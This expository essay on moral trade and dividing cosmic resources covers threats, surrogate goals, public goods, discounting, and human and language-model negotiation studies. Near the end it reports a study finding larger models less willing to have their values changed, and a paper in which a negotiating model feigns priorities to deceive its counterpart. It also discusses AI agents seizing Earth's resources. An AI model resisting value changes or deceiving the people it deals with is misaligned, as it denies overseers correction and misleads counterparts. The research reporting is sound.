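Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world worse than it would have been without her. It may be hard to tell such a threat from an honest offer. Pelc points out that people have an incentive to misrepresent their beliefs in a moral trade, and someone who had no wish to eat meat could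 still demand something in return for not eating it.

How much one side can extract by making threats depends on what the victim has. After a 100-to-1 division, the Earth side holds only near resources, which are worth 1 percent of the maximum to the galaxy side. After a 3-to-1 division, they would be worth 25 percent. When the difference in weights is very large, a side can therefore make threats at little sacrifice to itself but has little to gain from them, unless the victim also owns something that both sides want.

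In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations where threats matter. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the fallback, and the parties then share the gains from agreeing instead. Each party therefore chooses the threat that most improves its bargaining position, even if it would hate to carry it out.

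The outcome is easy to calculate if the parties can pay each other in something they value equally. Let *s* be the largest total they can achieve together, and *d* the lead that one party can secure over the other when each tries to come out as far ahead as possible. The party with the lead gets (*s* + *d*)/2 and the other gets (*s* − *d*)/2 (Kohlberg and Neyman 2017, *Cooperative Strategic Games*).

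Suppose the Earth side and the galaxy side also have to divide 10 units of fuel, which are worth 1 each to both, and neither gets any fuel without an agreement. With no threats, they take 5 units each. Now suppose the galaxy side can destroy something on Earth that is worth 6 to the Earth side, but would lose 1 by doing so. If the talks fail, the Earth side ends up with −6 and the galaxy side with −1, so *d* is 5. The galaxy side gets 7.5 units of fuel without destroying anything.

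| Cost of the threat to the galaxy side | Galaxy side's fuel | Earth side's fuel |
|---|---|---|
| No threat available | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |

A side gains nothing by threatening harm that would hurt both sides equally. Each unit of harm that the galaxy side would also suffer reduces its share by half a unit, so its leverage comes from caring less about Earth than the Earth side does. The Earth side can win back some fuel if it has a threat of its own. If it could do 3 units of damage to the galaxy side while losing 1 unit itself, the galaxy side's share would fall from 7.5 to 6.5.

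Penalties can discourage someone from carrying out a threat even if they don't care about the damage. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's model to many players and consider a large population that can produce nothing without a regulator's approval. The power to refuse makes the regulator's position worth about a quarter of everyone's output. If the regulator expects a penalty of half the lost output for refusing without a valid reason, the position is worth only about 6 percent.

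The parties in Nash's model always reach an agreement, so nobody carries out a threat, but real negotiations can fail. In a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may make this demand before discovering that the other has done the same.

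Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a small risk of such failures could cancel much of the benefit of bargaining. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones. On others, there is a limit to how good the world can be but none to how bad, and no amount of good makes up for the bad. Even if someone weighs the two equally, some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to compensate for them.

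Even a small share of resources used to carry out threats might erase a party's gains from a division. Suppose the division raises a party's value from 0.5 to 0.99, and a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good by that party's values. If others use half a percent of all resources to carry out threats against the party, it loses its whole gain. If they use 1 percent, it would have preferred an empty universe.

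A party can also lose heavily to threats that nobody carries out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion. They also doubt that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

One proposal aims to make threats harmless even if they are carried out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Bob should then threaten to make the sphere instead, and if negotiations fail, the result is a useless sphere rather than Alice's death.

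This wouldn't stop extortion, because Bob would have no reason to threaten the sphere instead unless Alice were as willing to pay as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees this as an advantage, since neither side loses bargaining power by accepting the arrangement. It also discusses simulated wars, in which parties that can't agree accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. But if failing to agree does less harm, each side may be tempted to demand more. It is still unclear how to prevent this without discouraging the other side from taking part.

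### Hybrid goods

Concern for what the other side does can also increase the gains from a deal. A *hybrid good* is a use of resources that serves two value systems well at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two groups, one that cares only about bliss and one that cares mainly about wisdom. If each group controls half the resources and works alone, it gets half of what it wants, but if they together create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, each might get nearly everything it wants.

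How well this works depends on how much of the resources needed for one good can also serve the other. Suppose a blissful mind and a wise mind each require 1 unit of resources. If 0.8 of this goes to things that any mind needs, a mind that is both blissful and wise requires 1.2 units, and filling the universe with such minds gives each group 83 percent of its maximum. If only 0.2 is shared, the combined mind requires 1.8 units and each group gets 56 percent. If nothing is shared, combining the goods is no better than splitting the resources in half.

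For two parties with linear value, the shared part may be small if the best use of resources is very specific to each view, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect. The group that wants bliss would have no use for minds if some simpler structure produced bliss with fewer resources. A satiable party can be less exacting, because it has resources to spare once it has nearly everything it wants.

Similar values don't necessarily make a hybrid easier to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie and Bob both think worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so either of them would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia.

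A perfect hybrid between two equal parties can at most double what each would get alone, which is the same limit as for a division. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require one use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems, which is unlikely to exist. Smaller gains are easier to imagine. If a hundred equal parties would each get 1 percent of their maximum alone, a good that gave each of them 2 percent would double what they get.

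### Goods that everyone values a little

A *moral public good* is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. Reducing poverty in distant countries is an example. Forethought argues that such goods could produce far larger gains than hybrids, even between people who value resources linearly.

In one thought experiment, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at a thousandth of that. If they act alone, they all choose simulations and each gets 1. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets 1,000, because each values all million galaxies.

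The galaxies are all alike, so dividing them differently would gain nothing. Agreeing to switch is worth a thousand times as much as keeping one's own galaxy because every galaxy then counts towards everyone's total.

The gain depends on how many people take part and how much each of them owns. A thousand people with these preferences would only break even, and two would lose nearly all the value they would otherwise get. Anyone who held more than a thousandth of all the galaxies would do better to fill that share with self-simulations than to join an agreement in which everyone switched.

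Forethought also works through a case with more ordinary wants. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally. They get diminishing returns from basic goods like food and linear value from both self-simulations and the shared good, but they value self-simulations five billion times as much as the shared good. Without coordination, they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. With coordination, they spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good. By the same formula, each person's total value rises from 260 to 505. It only about doubles because ten billion people are twice the five billion needed for the shared good to match self-simulations.

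This works only if people share some values, but if they shared all of them, they would already fund the same things and have no need to trade. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as the good that all humanity shares. To that person, an agreement with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much as one with all ten billion people. Many people may also want something that others consider worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

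The harder condition is preventing free-riding. If everyone else switches, a person who keeps making simulations gets 1,000.999, while a person who joins in gets 1,000. The shared good shrinks by only a millionth, and the free-rider keeps a whole galaxy for private use. Everyone has this incentive, so it might be that nobody switches.

Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this problem, but came to doubt it. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs gives each person a reason to sign, but one irrational or misjudged person can stop it from taking effect. If only 90 percent need to sign, each person can hope the others will reach the threshold without them. Advanced technology might make things worse, because people who expected such a contract could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought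 therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for.

It also considers *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the idea that someone's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. Agents who reason this way can't expect to free-ride, because keeping their galaxy for themselves would be evidence that the others were doing the same. Even a dictator would have a reason to fund shared goods. But this works only for agents who accept this reasoning and think their choices are correlated closely enough with those of others.

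The argument also depends on how people respond when they can get more of a good for the same resources. If a million people agree to fund a shared good, each of them secures a million galaxies of it by giving up one galaxy of simulations. Someone with linear value switches completely to the shared good. But people today seldom move money from their own consumption to charity when they learn that a charity is extremely effective. Forethought says their behaviour fits a preference for spending a fixed fraction of their resources on each kind of good, regardless of how much they get for it. If this continued, coordination would not increase spending on the shared good at all.

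With some satiable preferences, spreading power widely can even reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose a hundred people each want one unit of a private good before spending anything on the shared good, and they are too few to make the shared good more attractive than that first unit. If they divide 1,000 units of resources, they use 100 privately and spend 900 on the shared good. A dictator with the same preferences would use one unit privately and spend 999 on the shared good.

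## Would powerful agents still want different things?

Two parties can gain from dividing resources only if they weight those resources differently. The parties to a deal over galaxies may be far richer than anyone alive today, or may be AI systems, and they may have spent a long time reflecting and competing. Several arguments suggest that such agents would come to weight resources alike, even if they disagreed about how to use them.

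### Indifferent to a place but not to its matter

Matter and energy help with almost any goal, so agents with very different aims might all try to get as much of both as they can. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model this idea mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it sends there. Its actions change the region and may use up resources or yield new ones. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

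An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region is worth the same to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that all of such an agent's best plans still take resources from the region, provided that taking them returns at least the resources it uses and lets the agent achieve more elsewhere. The same holds for an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

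They argue against the suggestion that powerful AI would ignore people because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Greater resources in space, they argue, would not give an AI a reason to leave Earth alone unless stripping Earth took more resources than it yielded. Their agent also trades with others only as long as it gains more from trade than it would from force.

In their example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region and the other regions have enough 0s, it burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it is indifferent to.

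The Bit Universe has only one agent, but we can add a second. Suppose a home side wants 1s only in the home region, a galaxy side wants them only in the far region, and every bit starts at 0. If each region has 100 bits, a side that wins everything can burn the other region and set all 100 of its own bits to 1. If the sides keep their own regions, each has to burn half its bits to set the other half to 1, so it gets 50. An even chance of winning everything also gives each side 50 on average. The two sides care about entirely different places but gain nothing from dividing them, because both are short of energy and either region can supply it.

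The gain reappears when one region is much larger than the other. In the table, each side's value is a fraction of what it would get from total victory.

| Size of the far region compared with the home region | Largest sum of the two sides' values |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 |
| 3 times | 1.50 |
| 10 times | 1.82 |
| 10,000 times | 1.9998 |

In the last case, the home side could keep its 100 bits, burn another 100 from the far region, and get everything it wants, while the galaxy side would still have 99.98 percent of its maximum. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the situation of a party attached to Earth and a party that wants galaxies is much closer to the last row than to the first. The usefulness of matter is a bigger problem when both parties are indifferent to place. Each then weights a region by its matter and energy, so their weights are the same unless they need different materials.

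Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that Benson-Tilsen and Soares make substantial assumptions about how regions and resources behave. Using a more general model, Tarsney argues that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth, but that we can't always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of near-absolute power. Similarly, when parties divide resources, almost any of them would prefer owning everything to owning a share, but whether a party would rather have Earth or a distant galaxy depends on what it wants.

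### Near resources as seed capital

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model space travel by making some regions unreachable until the agent has gathered and spent particular resources. Every party that starts on Earth, even one that wants only distant galaxies, likewise needs some nearby matter and energy early on.

The longer the delay, the more this adds to what a party loses by sparing Earth. Each year of waiting puts three or four galaxies out of reach, by the earlier estimate. Suppose a party needs one year of the Sun's entire output to launch its probes. If it leaves Earth its sunlight, it launches about 14 milliseconds later and loses about 160 stars. Those stars are worth hundreds of billions of times more to it than the sunlight alone, but they are less than one part in ten billion billion of all the stars within reach.

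The party gives up much more by sparing Earth if it needs Earth's factories. Suppose its industry doubles every year, and sparing Earth means starting with a thousandth of the equipment. It then needs ten more doublings, so it launches ten years late and loses about 36 galaxies. It would still accept this loss to avoid a fight that it had more than a 1 in 550 million chance of losing. Faster growth would reduce the loss. If industry doubled every month, the party would launch ten months late and lose only three galaxies.

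Earth's value as seed capital therefore outweighs the reasons to leave it alone only if the party has almost no fear of the people there and almost no concern for them. Even then, the home side might lend the party equipment or another planet for a few decades instead.

These figures assume that the parties have already agreed who gets which galaxies. If galaxies instead go to whoever arrives first, and all probes travel at the same speed, a party that launches a day before the other reaches every galaxy a day before it. Control of the solar system in the years before launch could then decide who gets everything else, so both sides would care almost entirely about that control.

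### Selection for patience

Differences in patience might disappear because patient people end up with most of the influence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that natural selection favours patience in the long run. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Those who care how their country is governed in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape that, while others use theirs to win today.

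This could happen quickly by cosmic standards. Suppose one group discounts at 5 percent a year and another at 0.5 percent, and the patient group's wealth grows 4.5 percentage points faster, as in a standard model with logarithmic utility. If the patient group starts with 1 percent of all wealth, it will have half after about a century and 99 percent after two. But if the parties divide the universe within ten years, it will have only about 1.6 percent by then. Forethought also notes that selection may not have time to work if people make the major decisions soon.

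Christiano offers two reasons why history doesn't show this pattern more clearly. Animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from distant goals. They also can't pass on their values reliably, since children form their own and foundations drift towards the values of the people they can hire. Machines might be able to copy their values exactly, which would remove the second obstacle. A reader objected that systems with such stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs.

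*Stratified Utopia* cites a similar argument by Robin Hanson, that competition eventually favours whoever can take longer views. The paper treats this as a threat to the division between Earth and the galaxies if the allocation comes late, because values that a modest amount of resources would satisfy might have died out by then.

Selection for patience need not make people want the same things. Christiano imagines one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Both have reason to gather resources first and spend them later, so selection doesn't favour either goal over the other. A patient person can also care about one place, such as a holy city, for as long as it exists.

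### Different goals, same weights

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little gain from trade between groups that value resources linearly and without discounting. Reflection might lead many groups to such views, and they suggest that great wealth and advice from superintelligent AI could too.

One argument for expecting people to disagree about what is valuable is that moral reflection has barely begun, and those who continue it may diverge. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both came to believe in maximising pleasure would want the same things only if they also agreed on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

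Having different goals would not help two agents trade, because both would still want as much matter and energy as possible, wherever it is. Advanced technology could therefore make people's goals differ more while making them more alike in how much they value different places, kinds of matter and times.

We don't know whether people would end up with such values. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of what their wealth might earn. This is weak evidence that getting richer does not by itself make people much more altruistic, but it doesn't show whether their other wants are linear.

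People might also ignore what they would conclude on reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical thought, you could no longer justify favouring them over anyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would see that more reflective version of themselves as alien and undesirable. Someone could stay attached to Earth for the same reason, even if they had no answer to the arguments against that attachment.

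### What could keep the weights apart

*Stratified Utopia* gives several reasons, besides attachment to sacred sites, why differences might last. One is that people with everyday values might deliberately fix those values early, so that they never come to want more and have to compete for resources that mean nothing to them now. This is a sensible bargaining move, since a party that will always be content with Earth is easier to make a deal with. But it may be unpopular. Christiano observes that people tend to dislike attempts to lock in values that no one has thought through.

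The allocation might also happen before values have time to change, perhaps as soon as someone can build self-replicating probes. The parties would then trade based on their weights at the time. This is the most convincing reply because it doesn't depend on predicting what people would want after a million years of reflection.

A third possibility is that both kinds of value change in parallel and the gap between them stays the same. This would preserve the gains from differences in patience, which depend only on the ratio of the two discount rates, but not the gains from differences over place. In the 100-to-1 example, suppose both sides come to value far resources a thousand times more relative to near ones. The gap is unchanged, in that the Earth side's ratio of near to far value is still 10,000 times the galaxy side's. But the Earth side now prefers far resources by 10 to 1, and the largest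 possible sum of the two sides' values falls from 1.98 to 1.09.

### How patient are people and language models?

Researchers measure patience by asking people to choose between money now and more money later. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that social scientists have used such questions to give countries patience scores. One of the studies it cites is the Global Preferences Survey (Armin Falk and colleagues, 2018).

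He and colleagues asked five language models how much money would make a one-hour delay acceptable to users from 193 countries. This measures the price of waiting time, which is different from discounting. For two of the models, average income explained more than 80 percent of the variation between countries. Patience scores explained less than 30 percent for every model. One model set the price at about $6.30 on average in Europe and $1.10 in Africa. AI systems that negotiate on people's behalf may infer what a client wants from the client's income and get the weights wrong.

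Tests of how steeply language models discount the future have given conflicting results. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered models sums of up to $1,000 over periods from a month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's.

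*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month to five years. The choices implied interest rates from 3.8 to 11.4 percent a year. If two parties discounted a constant flow of resources at these two rates, the impatient one could take the whole flow for the first ten years and the patient one could take it from then on. Each would get 68 percent of the value it places on having the whole flow forever.

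It is unclear how far such choices reflect stable preferences. Fish and colleagues found that most models were fairly consistent and that newer ones tended to be more so. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, showed no orderly pattern of discounting.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. But the small model they mainly studied still chose the larger sum about half the time, while several leading commercial models got at least 95 percent of these choices right. A small model that picks the later reward may not have taken the deadline into account.

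A model's patience also depends on its instructions and training. When Fish and colleagues specified an interest rate, nearly all the models they tested applied it correctly in at least 94 percent of choices. Vaguer instructions worked less well. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), most models barely responded when told to focus on the future, and OpenAI's GPT-4o became less patient.

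Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a model favour long-term options by altering its internal activity. Attitudes to risk seem similarly adjustable. Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that twelve models were all averse to risk, but that their preferences changed with the prompt and that further training could produce a chosen attitude. Differences in patience between AI systems may therefore last only as long as the people who build and use them want different things.

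There is also some evidence that AI systems' values are converging. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred models' values from many choices between two outcomes, and found that larger models had more similar values. They suggest that the models learned these values from similar training data. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which would help preserve any remaining differences.

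Two systems with similar values have no need to divide resources if they want the same state of the world, but they are rivals if each wants resources for itself.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that these systems' values are linear. When Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives or the amount of wellbeing at stake, a logarithmic curve often fitted the models' choices very well. On such a curve, each doubling adds the same amount of value, so returns diminish quickly. But the choices involved people rather than galaxies, and the researchers left out cases where the curve fitted badly.

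### From months to eons

Even perfectly consistent choices about money would tell us little about how much people value the distant future. Someone who doesn't discount at all should still take $100 today over $103 next year if they can invest it at 5 percent. Their choice may reflect only the return they expect on their money, not how much they care about next year.

What the results imply about longer delays also depends on how we extend them beyond the period tested. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or up to thirty times as much after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a benefit after *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) of its immediate value, so the discount rate falls as the delay grows. *Exponential* discounting, in which the rate stays constant, fitted poorly. Larger models' choices tended to be closer to the hyperbolic curve,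 as people's often are.

Suppose two parties both start by discounting at 5 percent a year, one exponentially and the other hyperbolically. A dollar five years away is worth 78 cents to the first and 80 cents to the second, so a five-year test would hardly distinguish them. But if they are dividing a constant flow that lasts a trillion years, the first 40 years receive 86 percent of the exponential party's total weight and 4 percent of the hyperbolic party's.

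The first century is enough to satisfy the exponential party almost fully. A party that doesn't discount would have to wait 41 billion years to give the hyperbolic party even 87 percent of its maximum. It would still keep 96 percent of its own maximum, so both would gain a great deal. But the length of the wait depends on whether the other party discounts exponentially or hyperbolically, a difference that the test could barely detect.

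Questions about money also don't measure whether an agent cares where resources are. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A similar tenfold preference for resources in the Milky Way over those elsewhere would be far too weak to matter with 20 billion galaxies in reach.

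## Do negotiators find these trades in practice?

Two parties with different priorities can gain from the difference only if they discover it. Each has to infer the other's priorities from offers and conversation, and may have reasons to mislead the other. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the 1970s, and researchers now give similar exercises to language models.

### Scoring a deal

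In a typical experiment, two people negotiate over several issues at once. Each has a private table showing how many points every possible outcome is worth to them. Here is an invented version for a job offer, where a compromise on any issue earns a proportional number of points.

| Issue | Candidate's points | Employer's points |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 30 for the highest | 30 for the lowest |
| Moving costs | 40 if the employer pays | 10 if the candidate pays |
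| Start date | 10 for the latest | 40 for the earliest |
| Remote work | 20 for fully remote | 20 for fully remote |

If the two meet halfway on every issue, each gets 50 points. If instead the employer pays the moving costs, the candidate starts early and works remotely, and they split the difference on salary, each gets 75. A pair that meets halfway therefore gets two-thirds of the best possible total while missing every gain that comes from their different priorities.

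Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, distinguish two mistakes that lead to such deals. In a fixed-sum error, negotiators assume the other side's priorities mirror their own, so one side's gain must be the other's loss. In an incompatibility error, they don't notice that both sides want the same thing on an issue, such as remote work here. The two errors appeared unrelated. People who learned the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned them late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they report that people typically begin with the fixed-sum assumption, but many correct it as they talk.

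Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec later reviewed 32 studies and found that in one in five agreements, the parties wanted the same outcome on an issue but failed to choose it, according to Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. That is a high failure rate for a gain that requires no concession from either side. But it doesn't measure how often people miss trades between different priorities, which are harder to find because each side has to give something up. Dividing galaxies also offers no equivalent to both sides wanting remote work, because they can't both own the same galaxy.

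Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *PieArena*, where 23 pairs of business students negotiated a job offer with several issues. On average, the pairs captured 87 percent of the largest possible joint gain over having no deal. These students were finishing a course on negotiation, so untrained people might do worse. They also received a list of the issues and exact values for each outcome, which people outside a classroom have to work out for themselves.

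### Sinai and the Spratly Islands

The best-known territorial example is the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967. Egypt wanted its land back, and Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Dividing the peninsula would have given each only part of what it wanted. Under the 1978 Camp David agreement, Egypt recovered the whole peninsula and accepted limits on the forces it could keep there.

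An example with invented weights shows why this was better than a line on the map. If Sinai is treated as a single piece of land, an even split gives each side half of its maximum. But sovereignty and control over military forces can be treated as two separate resources. If Egypt places 0.8 of its weight on sovereignty and 0.2 on military control, and Israel does the opposite, each gets 0.8 of its maximum by taking the one it values more. As with the siblings' river fields and hill fields, distinguishing between the resources in more detail increases what both sides can get. But no experimenter had listed the issues for the Sinai negotiators, who had to see for themselves that the two rights could be separated.

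Egypt and Israel reached this trade in stages. The earlier Sinai II agreement had already combined further Israeli withdrawals with demilitarised zones and zones of limited forces, as the Center for Israel Education's *Sinai II Accords, Egyptian-Israeli Disengagement Agreement* describes. The agreement also placed American civilians in Sinai to monitor compliance.

The trade was possible partly because Israel's leader, Menachem Begin, had no religious attachment to Sinai. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000) contrasts Sinai with the West Bank, which is part of the historic Land of Israel and by then had more than 150,000 Israeli residents. The town that Israel gave up in Sinai had only a few thousand. Negotiators can separate sovereignty from security in the West Bank too, but this helps much less if both sides care mostly about sovereignty.

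Camp David is also weak evidence about what two parties can achieve by themselves. According to a Brookings (2016) chapter, Egypt and Israel would probably not have reached agreement alone. The United States could mediate and use its wealth and military power to make commitments to each. Parties dividing the whole affectable universe might have no such outsider.

In *Camp David*, Brams and Togman (1996) use the Camp David agreement to illustrate adjusted winner, a procedure that gives each issue to the side that values it more and then evens out the result. The procedure requires each side to distribute 100 points over the disputed issues, but neither government did so. Applying it afterwards means guessing each side's priorities, and with hindsight it is easy to choose numbers that make a known settlement look natural.

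Brams has also applied fair division to the Spratly Islands, a group of more than 230 islands and reefs in the South China Sea. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei claim some or all of them, and the surrounding waters may hold large deposits of oil and gas. He and David Denoon set out the approach in *Fair Division* (1996). In a version published by the Rising Powers Initiative, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would first divide the islands using adjusted winner, and the ASEAN claimants would then divide their share among themselves.

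This plan could miss some possible gains. The ASEAN countries would have to merge their priorities into one set of points before dealing with China, and averaging different priorities hides some of the swaps they could make. The plan also covers only sovereignty, not economic development, freedom of passage or regional security. A country that mainly wanted gas might give up its claim to a reef in return for drilling rights, much as Egypt accepted military limits in return for land.

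*Apportionment and Sequential Allocation* (2013) proposes a different method for dividing the same islands, adapted from a rule for allotting legislative seats, and concludes that it would also produce an efficient division that leaves nobody envious. The claimants have not adopted either plan, so we don't know what points they would submit or whether they would accept the result.

### Language models as negotiators

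With language models, researchers can run thousands of negotiations and know exactly how much each side values each issue. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such exercise, a competition led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, producing about 120,000 negotiations.

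When several issues were at stake, agents with friendlier instructions created more joint value, mainly because they reached agreement more often. Once two agents had a deal, friendliness made no significant difference to its total value. Domineering agents won more points for themselves and slightly reduced the total. By the competition's figures, about 31 percent of the multi-issue negotiations ended without a deal. In the rest, the total averaged about 4,300 points and typically varied by only 2 percent. Because these scores are not shares of a maximum, the small variation could mean that nearly all the agents found the good trades or that nearly all of them missed the same ones.

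Zhu and colleagues had 13 models from 2025 negotiate the same job offer as the business students, each against a copy of itself. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 captured between 94 and 96 percent of the possible joint gain, significantly more than the students. Six models did significantly worse than the students. When Zhu and colleagues added software that prompted each model to track the other side's apparent preferences and plan its next moves, no model did significantly worse than the students.

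*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds even smaller losses in simulated bargaining between companies in a supply chain. The most capable models always reached a deal and fell about one percentage point short of full efficiency.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Mind or Message?*. They built 40 scenarios with five issues each and calculated the value of all 3,125 possible agreements in every scenario. Two issues offered a swap, one was a pure conflict, one had an outcome both sides wanted, and one hardly mattered. Agents from two model families reached a deal in 96 percent of 160 negotiations, but they lost a fifth of the available joint value, and fewer than 1 percent of the deals were on the frontier. In 77 percent of the deals, the agents failed to make full use of the issue on which they wanted the same outcome.

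Li and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the agents picked at random among the deals that both sides would accept.

| Negotiators | Share of the maximum joint value or gain |
|---|---|
| Business students (Zhu and colleagues) | 87% |
| Models paired with copies of themselves (Zhu and colleagues) | 75–96% |
| The same models with help tracking and planning (Zhu and colleagues) | 86–97% |
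| Models in five-issue scenarios (Li and colleagues) | 80% |
| Random acceptable deals in those scenarios (Li and colleagues) | 76% |

The 80 percent looks much less impressive when compared with the random deals. By talking to each other, the agents recovered only about 15 percent of the value that a random choice would have lost. We need a similar baseline for the students' 87 percent to tell how much of it came from trading priorities. The two studies also measure different things, since Zhu and colleagues count only gains over having no deal.

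The agents did badly partly because they misjudged each other's priorities. After a negotiation, a model correctly named the other side's top priority 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random guess. Li and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to a model that had not taken part and varied only the priorities it was assigned. It was right 67 percent of the time when its priorities matched those of the negotiator it was judging, and 52 percent when they were reversed. Its guesses were partly biased toward its own priorities, which is close to the fixed-sum error that people make.

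Telling a model what the other side wants may not be enough, however. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms such as price, delivery and warranty. They scored each deal for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (that side's ideal). In some negotiations, they gave one or both sides a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood this information. But when only the seller had it, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The sellers used what they knew to please the buyer and asked for too little in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't.

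When both sides had the information, their combined score rose only from 1.10 to 1.15. Cosentino and colleagues then required informed agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. The requirement brought the deals no closer to the frontier, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

These failures look like limits of particular models rather than of bargaining itself. The best models of 2025 outperformed trained students on one exercise, and today's are considerably stronger. Lack of skill may therefore matter little by the time anyone divides galaxies. But more skilled negotiators would still have an incentive to mislead each other, and they might also be better at it.

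### Hiding what you want

Yang and Nyarko explain why negotiators keep their priorities to themselves. If one side reveals what it cares about most, both sides may get a better deal, but only the side that spoke risks being exploited. For example, a buyer who admits to an urgent deadline may face a higher price.

A negotiator can also pretend to want what the other side wants, then give it up in exchange for a concession. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, a 2025 paper, gives an example in which two countries negotiate over a river. Each assigns 10 points to five issues.

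| Issue | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 5 | 2 |
| Hydropower | 1 | 4 |
| Fishing rights | 1 | 2 |
| Seasonal flexibility | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 1 |

In the paper's example, Country A leads Country B to believe that hydropower is A's central concern, and A ends up better off than B. A uses cautious phrasing and avoids outright contradictions, so the conversation scores as only mildly deceptive when measured by the number of false statements.

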